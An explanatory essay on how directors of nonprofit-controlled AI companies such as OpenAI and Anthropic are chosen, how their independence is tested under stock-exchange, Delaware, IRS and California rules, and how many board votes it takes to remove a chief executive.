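# Board independence and composition at nonprofit-controlled AI companies

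## How a nonprofit board comes to govern an AI company

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, sell access to their models, and their investors hope for a return. They differ from most companies of their size in who chooses their directors. A charitable foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI's operating company. Most of Anthropic's board is elected by a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

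Both designs rest on the idea that people who gain nothing from higher profits can put a public purpose first when doing so costs money, and can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who will not. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. How far directors can act against a chief executive, and make the decision last, depends partly on ordinary company and charity law.

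### Boards, managers and duties

A board of directors meets periodically to oversee a company, while managers, led by the chief executive, run it from day to day. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless its charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction" let directors leave the running of the company to executives while keeping authority over them. Shareholders have no such authority. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, describes their rights to oversee the business as attenuated.

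*The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide to its company law, lists long-term strategy and "the hiring and firing of executive officers" among the board's decisions. The chief executive therefore works for the board. Chief executives usually sit on the board too, so the other directors serve alongside the person they are there to judge.

Directors owe two fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to learn what is material to a decision before they make it, and to read critically what management gives them. A court reviewing their conduct will look at how much time they had, what they read and whether they took expert advice, and it will normally intervene only against gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and not to use their position for their own ends. A charter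 can free directors from personal liability for money damages for breaching the duty of care, but never for breaching the duty of loyalty.

Delaware's courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and they make it carefully and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. If most of them do have a conflicting interest, they may lose this protection, and they will generally have to prove that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the corporation.

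The law therefore protects a careful, disinterested board whether it dismisses a successful chief executive or keeps a troubling one, so the decision depends heavily on who the directors are.

### What changes without owners

A nonprofit corporation also has a board. Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits, so that board works under the same code as a company's. But a nonprofit has no shareholders, and the people who control it may not take its surplus as profit, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. It can earn a great deal of money but must spend it on its purpose.

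The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the leading economic theory of nonprofits on the bar on distributing profits, and recent scholarship such as *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still starts from it. He calls the underlying problem contract failure. When customers or donors cannot check the quality of what they pay for, they have reason to prefer a supplier who cannot keep the money saved by doing the job badly. The safety of an AI system is similarly hard for outsiders to check, so the theory partly applies to a company like OpenAI.

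But owners also constrain directors, and a nonprofit has no owners. Shareholders can vote directors out, sue them, or sell their shares and let the price fall. *Constraining Managers Without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2005) examines how well state rules can constrain nonprofit managers instead, using an index of each American state's legal and reporting rules for nonprofits to study their effects.

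Most charities have a self-perpetuating board, in which the sitting directors choose their own successors. The directors are usually also responsible for correcting one another. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, describe how this arrangement also closes off lawsuits. In Delaware, only a charity's members may sue on its behalf. Unless the charity's own documents provide otherwise, its members are the people who elect the directors, commonly the directors already in office.

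That leaves the state attorney general as the main outside enforcer. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does, but disputes over who may sit on the nonprofit's board fall to Delaware alone. The federal tax authority can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but it is concerned mainly with whether the charity pursues some valid charitable purpose, and much less with whether that purpose is the one in its founding documents.

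Aprill and colleagues expected little from any of these offices. They called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" towards nonprofits and thought that small budgets would keep state and federal regulators from intervening effectively. This proved too pessimistic about OpenAI, where both attorneys general intervened within two years. But they were responding to a restructuring worth many billions of dollars, which is easier to notice than a board that has gradually stopped questioning its chief executive.

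### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations, a form Delaware created in 2013. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit it is to promote. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter.

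A July 2026 Delaware court ruling illustrates how much freedom this leaves. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education, had agreed to convert debt into shares, which would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued because the directors had not pursued alternatives that might have been worth more to them. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. The court refused to extend that duty to a public benefit corporation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

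The statute lets directors pursue a public benefit but puts little pressure on them to do so. Directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no enforceable duty to the people the benefit is meant to serve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. Who appoints the directors therefore matters more than the company's legal form.

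### OpenAI's chain of control

OpenAI began in December 2015 solely as a nonprofit, governed by one board. Its founding statement described a research organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from its backers (OpenAI, 2015). The backers were donors and received no shares.

Donations did not cover the computing power the researchers came to want. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money, and said it would need billions of dollars in the coming years (OpenAI, 2019). In what it called a "capped-profit" company, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, with a limit of 100 times for the first round. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

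The subsidiary was a limited partnership, a form in which limited partners supply money and a general partner makes the decisions. The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, a small company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company also managed a further subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft came to hold 49 per cent. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's financial interest was 50 per cent or less, but its board still governed every entity in the chain. The operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

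At the time of the 2019 announcement, three of the board's eight members worked for the company (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever). Under the rules in the announcement, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. The board dismissed Altman under this structure in 2023, when investors were valuing the business at $80 billion to $90 billion.

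OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they pressed the company, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. One condition was that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model.

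Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission, through a special class of shares called Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone appoints the Group's directors and can also remove them, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The board can decide to give up the stock, but must first notify the attorney general. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that the right to remove directors, unlike the right to appoint them, is not exclusive.

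OpenAI has removed its profit caps. According to its *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary equity that rises with the company's value, and at closing the Foundation held 26 per cent, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which put the whole Group at some $500 billion. At that valuation, shareholders would have needed about $10 billion worth of shares between them to sue over neglect of the public benefit.

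By the end of 2025, the Foundation's holding, including rights to further shares, had reached about $167 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that this link is a strength because the Foundation can spend more on its charitable work when the company does well. The same link means that a director who puts safety ahead of revenue may be shrinking the charity's endowment. The old structure created a weaker form of this conflict, since the nonprofit stood to receive everything above the caps, but that money was remote, whereas the value of the present stake changes with every new valuation.

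Before 2025 the nonprofit's directors governed the business directly and could dismiss its chief executive. The Group now has its own board, which is responsible for managing it. Foundation directors who want a different chief executive must persuade the Group's directors or replace them. For now, the two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI Report Card (2026), a review by critics of the company, lists eleven Foundation directors, all but two of whom also sit on the Group's board.

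The main alternative is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to offer shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who elect, and can generally remove, the majority of the company's directors.

### The argument for independent boards

The argument for putting outside directors in charge of such a company runs roughly as follows. The profitable course will eventually conflict with the safe or public-spirited one. The chief executive, staff and investors stand to gain from the profitable course, but outside directors do not, so they will judge by the mission. Their judgement will prevail because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. This argument depends on five separate conditions.

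1. The outside directors must be free of interests that bend their judgement. Shares in the company are the obvious case, but a business tie or an old friendship can have the same effect.
2. They must hold enough votes. How many is enough depends on the rules for attendance, majorities and ties, and on how many seats executives occupy.
3. They must know enough. Directors who learn about the company mainly from its chief executive may never hear of the thing they would have objected to.
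4. They must not owe their seats to the person they oversee. A chief executive who can choose directors, or ease them out, has some hold over them even if no money changes hands.
5. Their decision must hold once they have announced it. Employees can threaten to leave and investors can withhold money, and a board that gives way has lost the power it had on paper.

The argument fails if any one of these five conditions fails. Directors may be disinterested and well informed but lack the votes to dismiss anyone, or have the votes but not the information to know that they should. If, for illustration, each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). On real boards the conditions are probably not independent, because a chief executive who picks the directors can pick friends, who may ask fewer questions.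 If failures cluster in that way, the combined figure would be higher than 59 per cent, but it could not exceed the figure for the weakest condition.

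## What makes a director independent

Regulators, courts and companies can't directly observe whether a director's judgement is free, so they look for ties that tend to bias it. They disagree about which ties matter. A director employed by the company depends on management for pay, and so has reason not to dismiss the person who sets it. A director with a block of shares loses money when the company holds back a profitable model. A director who runs one of the company's customers may want its models cheaply and early, and one who runs a rival may not mind if the company does badly. An old friend may find it very hard to vote to dismiss the chief executive, even with no money at stake.

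Most tests of independence cover one or two of these ties in detail and the rest loosely or not at all. Which ties get detailed rules depends mainly on whom the rule-makers wanted to protect.

### The stock exchanges

The best-known tests of director independence come from the two main American stock exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. Neither exchange's rules bind OpenAI Group yet, because its shares are not listed. But the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and would then have to follow the rules of the exchange it chose.

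The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director counts as independent only if the board "affirmatively determines" that he or she has "no material relationship with the listed company". Material relationships include those through another organisation in which the director is a partner, shareholder or officer. The exchange puts this broad judgement first because it thinks no list could anticipate every conflict.

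It also sets fixed limits that no board can waive. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a director is not independent if, within the past three years, the company has employed the director, had a close relative of the director as an executive officer, or paid the director more than $120,000 in any 12-month period. Directors' fees do not count towards that sum.

Nasdaq's Rule 5605(a)(2) is similar. It excludes executives, employees, and anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, "would interfere with the exercise of independent judgment". It uses the same three-year period and $120,000 limit.

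The NYSE and Nasdaq set different limits on business dealings between a company and a director's firm. When a director runs a firm that buys from the company, the NYSE does not consider the director independent if the firm's payments in any of the last three financial years exceeded the greater of $1 million and 2 per cent of the firm's revenue. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 and 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue.

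The same person can fail the NYSE's limit on business payments and pass Nasdaq's. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $150 million pays OpenAI $10 million a year to use its models. The NYSE limit is 2 per cent of the start-up's revenue, or $3 million, so the start-up's chief executive could not count as an independent director of OpenAI. Nasdaq's limit is 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue. The recipient here is OpenAI, which reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, so the limit is about $650 million and the chief executive would pass.

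When a director's firm is a customer of the listed company, the NYSE measures how much the deal matters to the firm, while Nasdaq measures how much it matters to the listed company. The NYSE's test seems the better guide to whether a director can stand up to management, because a small firm that builds its product on OpenAI's models has far more to lose from a dispute than OpenAI does.

Neither exchange treats owning shares, even a large number, as a bar to independence. Their rules are meant to protect shareholders from managers, and a large shareholder has a strong reason to watch managers closely. This reasoning fails at a company controlled by a charity, where part of the directors' job is to resist investors' interests. A venture capitalist with a billion dollars invested in OpenAI Group could meet the fixed limits of both exchanges.

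### Delaware's courts

Delaware judges consider a director's independence only when someone sues, and then only for the decision in dispute. They ask whether the director could decide the matter on its merits, looking at the whole relationship rather than applying a list of thresholds.

In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other insiders of selling shares before bad news came out. The board gave the claims to a committee of two directors, both Stanford professors, who had joined after the trades. They recommended dropping the case. Neither depended on Oracle for a living, but one of the accused directors was a fellow Stanford professor who had taught one of them, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and was considering giving more. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine ruled that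 the committee had failed to prove its independence. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, meaning that people also act from loyalty, gratitude and a wish to get along with colleagues.

The burden of proof helped decide that case. A special committee must prove its independence, whereas shareholders who sue on a company's behalf usually have to plead facts that cast doubt on the directors' independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that being friends with Martha Stewart and moving in the same social circles did not cast enough doubt on the independence of her company's directors.

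The same court found a strong enough tie in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Whether the suit could go ahead depended on whether W. J. Rankin, a director and the company's retired finance chief, was independent. Rankin owed his career to the family of the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after Rankin. A lower court had considered him independent because he had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the roles of chair and chief executive. The Supreme Court thought that a person might well oppose a friend on a question like that and still be unable to decide fairly whether to sue him. Deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive is more like deciding whether to sue him than like voting on whether he should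 also be chair.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed this inquiry for listed companies. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, a court must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Opponents argued that the amendment took away powers that the state constitution gives the Court of Chancery, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in early 2026.

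The amendment does not yet help OpenAI Group's directors. Once the company's shares are listed, a court would give weight to the board's own finding about a colleague's independence, and a shareholder who objected to a friendship like Rankin's would have to prove more. The OpenAI Foundation will never have listed shares, so a court would still examine its directors case by case, even though most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

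### Tests for charities

American charities state how many "independent voting members" their boards have on Form 990, a public form they file each year with the IRS, the federal tax authority. Under the form's instructions, a director is not independent if the charity or a related organisation employs them, or has paid them more than $10,000 in the year as a contractor. The exchanges' figure is $120,000. Including related organisations matters at OpenAI because nearly all its commercial business runs through OpenAI Group.

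Business dealings also count against a director's independence if they are large enough to appear on the form's schedule of insider transactions, as payments of more than $100,000 in a year usually are. The schedule covers a director's company only if directors and certain other insiders, together with their families, control more than 35 per cent of it. A director can donate any amount and remain independent. The organization reports only the number of independent directors, and the form sets no minimum, so a board with few independent members can report that without having to change.

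Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code allows no more than 49 per cent of a charity's directors to be "interested persons". These are people the charity is paying for services they provided within the previous 12 months (not counting reasonable directors' fees) and those people's close relatives. In November 2023, three of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were OpenAI executives. That is 50 per cent, which would have exceeded the limit by one director if the limit had applied to the nonprofit and the executives' pay had counted as coming from it.

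But the cap almost certainly did not apply, because it governs charities formed under California's own nonprofit law, and OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI in 2025 treats it as a "foreign" nonprofit and does not mention section 5227. Even if the cap applied, it would change little today. Altman is the only executive on the Foundation's board, and on a literal reading of the rule he might not count toward the cap, since he works for the business rather than the charity.

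### A shareholders' test in a charity

The exchanges tightened their rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and reformers soon urged charities to do the same. The legal scholar Dana Brakman Reiser questioned this in *Director Independence in the Independent Sector* (2007). The case against using a shareholders' test for charities is that their directors have a different job. A listed company's goal is fairly simple to state, and its share price gives outsiders a rough measure of success. A charity's directors must also judge what its mission requires. The people best able to do so often have ties to the charity, as founders, staff, donors or people it serves. A strict test can replace them with outsiders who are good at spotting self-dealing but know or care less about the mission.

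The objection has some force at OpenAI. Many people who understand the risks of advanced AI have worked for one of a few companies. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He meets the exchanges' employment rule because he left OpenAI more than three years earlier. If he had left in 2024, he would have failed it, though his expertise would have been much the same.

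Joining the OpenAI board does not seem to have made Christiano less willing to criticise the company. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of AI. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

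The objection defends ties to a charity's cause, but the disputed ties at OpenAI are mostly to its for-profit business. A director can know a great deal about AI safety without running a company that buys OpenAI's products. A charity also has no shareholders who could vote out a conflicted board, so a conflict may do more damage before anyone corrects it. The sums at OpenAI are also much larger than at most charities. These are reasons to keep a strict test for commercial ties and to look for knowledge of the mission separately.

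Even a strict independence test should not disqualify every customer. So many large companies now buy AI services from OpenAI or its competitors that this would exclude much of the pool of experienced chief executives. The test has to distinguish executives whose firms could easily switch providers from those whose firms depend on the relationship.

### OpenAI's own standards

OpenAI's first rule, the 2019 limit on directors with a stake in the partnership, addressed investors' influence rather than management's. By 2023 OpenAI also described its board as majority independent and said its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. It kept the commitment to a majority of independent directors in the 2025 restructuring, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, but changed its terms.

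Paragraph 15 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General sets the present standard, which requires a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent directors. These directors may not be employees or members of management, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Read alone, those words are stricter than Nasdaq's, since many more relationships *could* compromise a person's judgment than *would* interfere with it. They are also broad enough to cover shareholdings and ties to customers, rivals and friends.

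But paragraph 15 leaves the decision to "the determination of the PBC Board", so OpenAI Group's directors judge one another, and several have business ties of their own to defend. Boards of listed companies also judge their own members, but they must apply fixed limits set by the exchanges. Federal disclosure rules also require them to name their independent directors and describe the kinds of dealings they considered. Paragraph 15 sets no dollar limit or look-back period and doesn't require the board to publish its reasons. It also applies only to the Group's board, and the memorandum has no equivalent requirement for the Foundation's. OpenAI has therefore replaced a narrow rule that outsiders could check, whether a director held a stake, with a broad one that they mostly cannot.

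| Test | Pay or employment that rules a director out | Business ties that rule a director out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Employment within 3 years; over $120,000 in any 12 months | Payments above $1 million or 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, whichever is greater | The board, within fixed limits |
| Nasdaq | Employment within 3 years; over $120,000 in any 12 months | Payments above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | The board, within fixed limits |
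| Delaware courts | No fixed limit | Any tie strong enough to sway the decision, including friendship | A judge, after a lawsuit |
| IRS Form 990 | Employment during the year; over $10,000 as a contractor | Usually over $100,000 a year with the director or a company that insiders control | The charity, which reports a count |
| California section 5227 | Any pay for services in the past 12 months | None, unless the charity pays the director for services | The charity; a court if someone sues |
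| OpenAI Group, since 2025 | Current employment or management role | Any that "could compromise their judgment" | The Group's board |

### Hard cases at OpenAI

Most of these rules would not count Sam Altman as independent, because he is the chief executive. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, although OpenAI acknowledged a small indirect interest through an investment fund. He is reportedly taking no equity in the restructured company either, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the 2019 rule, which covered only stakes in the partnership, an executive in Altman's position could vote even on matters where investors and the mission might conflict, although the board had to supervise him.

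A director who owns no equity in OpenAI can still profit from what it buys, so a rule about shares alone will miss some financial interests. OpenAI Report Card puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. Most of that is his stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company with which OpenAI has discussed buying power. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

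Adam D'Angelo does not work for OpenAI, but he is chief executive of Quora, whose app Poe gives users access to chatbots from several AI developers. Quora is therefore a customer of OpenAI and, in some respects, a competitor of ChatGPT. Under the NYSE's rule, his independence would depend on whether Quora's payments to OpenAI exceed $1 million or 2 per cent of Quora's revenue. Neither figure is public, but a business that resells access to other companies' models could easily spend that much on them. Under Nasdaq's rule, he would not be independent if Quora's payments exceeded 5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which is very unlikely.

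D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 memorandum, according to OpenAI Report Card. Neither exchange's fixed limits cover this, since he does not run or control Cerebras. The NYSE's general test could cover it, because that test includes relationships a director has as a shareholder of another organisation.

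None of the tests sets a fixed limit for rivals. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, but it is meant to prevent collusion rather than divided loyalty. The effect of a competing business on a director's judgement is hard to predict. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so his ties to OpenAI did not make him loyal to its chief executive. But a director with a competing product may gain when the company is in trouble, and colleagues or staff may doubt his motives even if they are sound. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, was more cautious and left the nonprofit's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with companies in his firm's portfolio that used OpenAI's technology.

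Bret Taylor's independence matters more than most directors' because he chairs both boards. He is also chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots using OpenAI's models and is one of OpenAI's official partners. His case resembles the $150 million start-up in the earlier example. He would easily pass Nasdaq's fixed limit but might well fail the NYSE's. A Delaware judge would ask how badly Sierra would suffer if OpenAI's management turned against it, rather than apply either percentage. That depends partly on how easily Sierra could switch to another developer's models.

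David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, a large American financial company. OpenAI profiles both firms as customers on its website. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of the appointments describes the men's careers and philanthropy, but neither mentions that their firms buy from OpenAI nor calls either man independent.

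BNY's revenue is about $20 billion a year, so under the NYSE's rule it could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year before Vince lost his independence. Nubank's limit is also in the hundreds of millions, and both men probably pass the exchanges' fixed limits. Form 990 would probably treat them differently. Vélez controls most of the votes at Nubank, which is above the form's 35 per cent threshold, so he would probably not count as independent if Nubank bought more than $100,000 a year from OpenAI Group. Vince is a hired chief executive without that control of BNY, so he would still count as independent. Yet either bank could change its AI supplier without much harm, and there is no obvious reason why Vélez would find it harder than Vince to vote against Altman.

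The two appointments may matter more for the new directors' outlook. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing. Directors with banking experience may pay close attention to what future shareholders want, even if they own no shares themselves, and no test of independence measures this.

### The critics' finding and OpenAI's position

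In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed each paragraph of the memorandum and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15. The group said that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six were Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez, Vince and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. The group conceded that Altman is the only employee or manager on the board, so OpenAI meets the requirement if independence only means not being an employee or manager. It argued that other ties could still affect a director's judgement when the mission and the company's financial interests diverge.

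By contrast, OpenAI's description of its structure calls every Foundation director it had in October 2025 except Altman independent, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. It doesn't explain why any individual director qualifies, and its list predates Vélez, Vince and Christiano joining the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses, the names of the directors who meet it, and the members of the Group's committees that only independent directors may join.

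Paragraph 15 applies to the Group's board, which has nine members because Christiano and Zico Kolter sit only on the Foundation's. The nine are the six directors on the critics' list plus Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. A majority is five, so OpenAI complies if its board can properly find that two of the five outside directors with business ties are independent.

OpenAI can probably defend its claim that most of its directors are independent. Vince's tie looks slight by any of the tests, and Vélez passes all but the strictest. The link that critics cite for Ogunlesi is to the AI industry rather than to a contract with OpenAI. The case against Taylor and D'Angelo is stronger, because their own companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could concede both and still have six independent directors out of nine, but it would then have to explain why Taylor, who chairs both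 boards, was not independent.

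## How many votes it takes to remove a chief executive

Even if all eight of OpenAI Group's outside directors were independent by the strictest test, they could dismiss Sam Altman only if enough of them attended a valid meeting and voted to remove him. The number required depends on Delaware's default rules, each company's changes to those rules, and who attends.

Altman is both an officer and a director of the company, and the law treats the two positions separately. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, officers serve on terms set by the board or the bylaws (a company's internal rules), so a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but normally only the shareholders can remove a director. Where a single class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause (without alleging misconduct). A dismissed chief executive may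 therefore stay on the board, and vote on the choice of a successor, until the shareholders act.

### Quorums and majorities

A Delaware board needs a quorum, by default a majority of the total number of directors, to vote. The bylaws can raise the quorum, or lower it to as little as one third of the total unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) forbids a lower figure.

Once there is a quorum, a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the company's documents require more. A majority is half the directors present, rounded down, plus one. The legal threshold depends on the number of directors present rather than the votes cast, so attending and abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

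| Seats on the board | Default quorum | Votes to pass a motion if everyone attends | Votes to pass a motion if only a quorum attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (OpenAI's nonprofit, November 2023) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 (Anthropic) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 (OpenAI Group, late 2026) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 (OpenAI Foundation, late 2026) | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Under the default rules, three directors on a nine-member board could dismiss the chief executive if four others were absent. Few boards would do this, since the absent directors could reverse the decision at the next meeting.

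The total number of directors includes empty seats. As the only remaining director on Applied Energetics' three-seat board, George Farley issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not do either at a meeting, because the quorum was two. The law firm Reed Smith (2020) explains that he could not avoid the quorum requirement by signing a written consent either.

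A board that acts without meeting usually does so by written consent, which every director must give on paper or electronically. This suits routine business, but a chief executive who is also a director can block their own dismissal by refusing to sign.

A board can also delegate the decision to a committee. If the committee has only outside directors, they can meet without the chief executive and decide by a majority of the committee's quorum. But the outside directors must first win a vote of the full board to create the committee and give it that power.

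Each director normally has one vote. A company's certificate can give some directors more votes than others, and "majority" then means a majority of votes rather than of people. OpenAI's nonprofit is a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders. The statute gives nonstock corporations more freedom, letting their certificates set a quorum below one third or replace management by a board altogether. A charity's founders could in principle let two directors out of nine dismiss the chief executive, or give the decision to someone outside the board. OpenAI's original certificate, from December 2015, did neither.

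### OpenAI's six directors in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit sent its bylaws to California's charity regulator in August 2017, along with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The bylaws let the board remove any officer, with or without cause, and gave each director one vote. They differed from Delaware's defaults in two ways that made it easier to remove a chief executive.

First, the quorum was a majority of the directors "then in office", so empty seats did not count. This could have mattered in 2023, when three of the nine directors left the nonprofit's board between March and July. If the board still had nine seats, Delaware's default quorum would have been five, one more than the four directors who dismissed Altman. Under the 2017 wording, four of the remaining six were enough. If OpenAI had formally cut the board to six seats, the quorum would have been four under either rule. Fortune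 (2023) reported that the board had six seats.

Second, the directors were also the nonprofit's members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss the chief executive but has to ask the shareholders to remove him as a director. OpenAI's directors could do both. However, the 2015 certificate states that the corporation "shall not have any members". A director whom the others had removed might have used that inconsistency to argue that they had no power to do so.

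OpenAI must have changed these bylaws, because they capped the board at seven members and the board had eight by 2019. But the power to remove directors seems to have remained. *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from November 2023, reports that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members.

In November 2023, three of OpenAI's six directors worked for the company. They were Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. If the three outside directors had wanted to dismiss Altman and all three employees had been against it, the result would have depended on how many of the employees attended.

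| Directors present | Votes to pass a motion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outsiders | No quorum | No valid vote |
| 3 outsiders, 1 insider | 3 | Passes 3–1 |
| 3 outsiders, 2 insiders | 3 | Passes 3–2 |
| 3 outsiders, 3 insiders | 4 | Fails 3–3 |

The insiders could have protected Altman by all attending or by all staying away. They would have lost if only one or two had come, although a lone insider could probably have broken the quorum by leaving before the vote.

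Sutskever sided with the three outside directors. Together the four were a quorum and a majority of the full board, so Altman and Brockman could not have stopped them by voting against the motion or staying away. But if any one of the four had changed sides, the vote at a full meeting would have been 3–3 and the motion would have failed. That gave them a practical reason not to let Altman know in advance.

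### Planning a removal in secret

In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp.* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether directors may plan a dismissal without telling the chief executive. Eldon Klaassen had founded Allegro, a software company, and held most of its common stock. The other four directors had lost confidence in him and agreed to replace him at a regular board meeting in November 2012. They told him only at the meeting, after discussing the matter without him.

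Klaassen at first accepted the change and helped with the handover, but he sued about seven months later. He argued that the directors should have warned him and that they had misled him about why they wanted the company's lawyer to attend.

The court ruled against Klaassen. Directors have no default right to advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss, even when the subject is their own dismissal. The court did not approve of deception, but it held that deceiving a director makes a board's decision voidable rather than void, which would mean it never had any effect. A voidable decision stands unless someone entitled to object does so in time, and Klaassen had accepted the decision for too long to challenge it.

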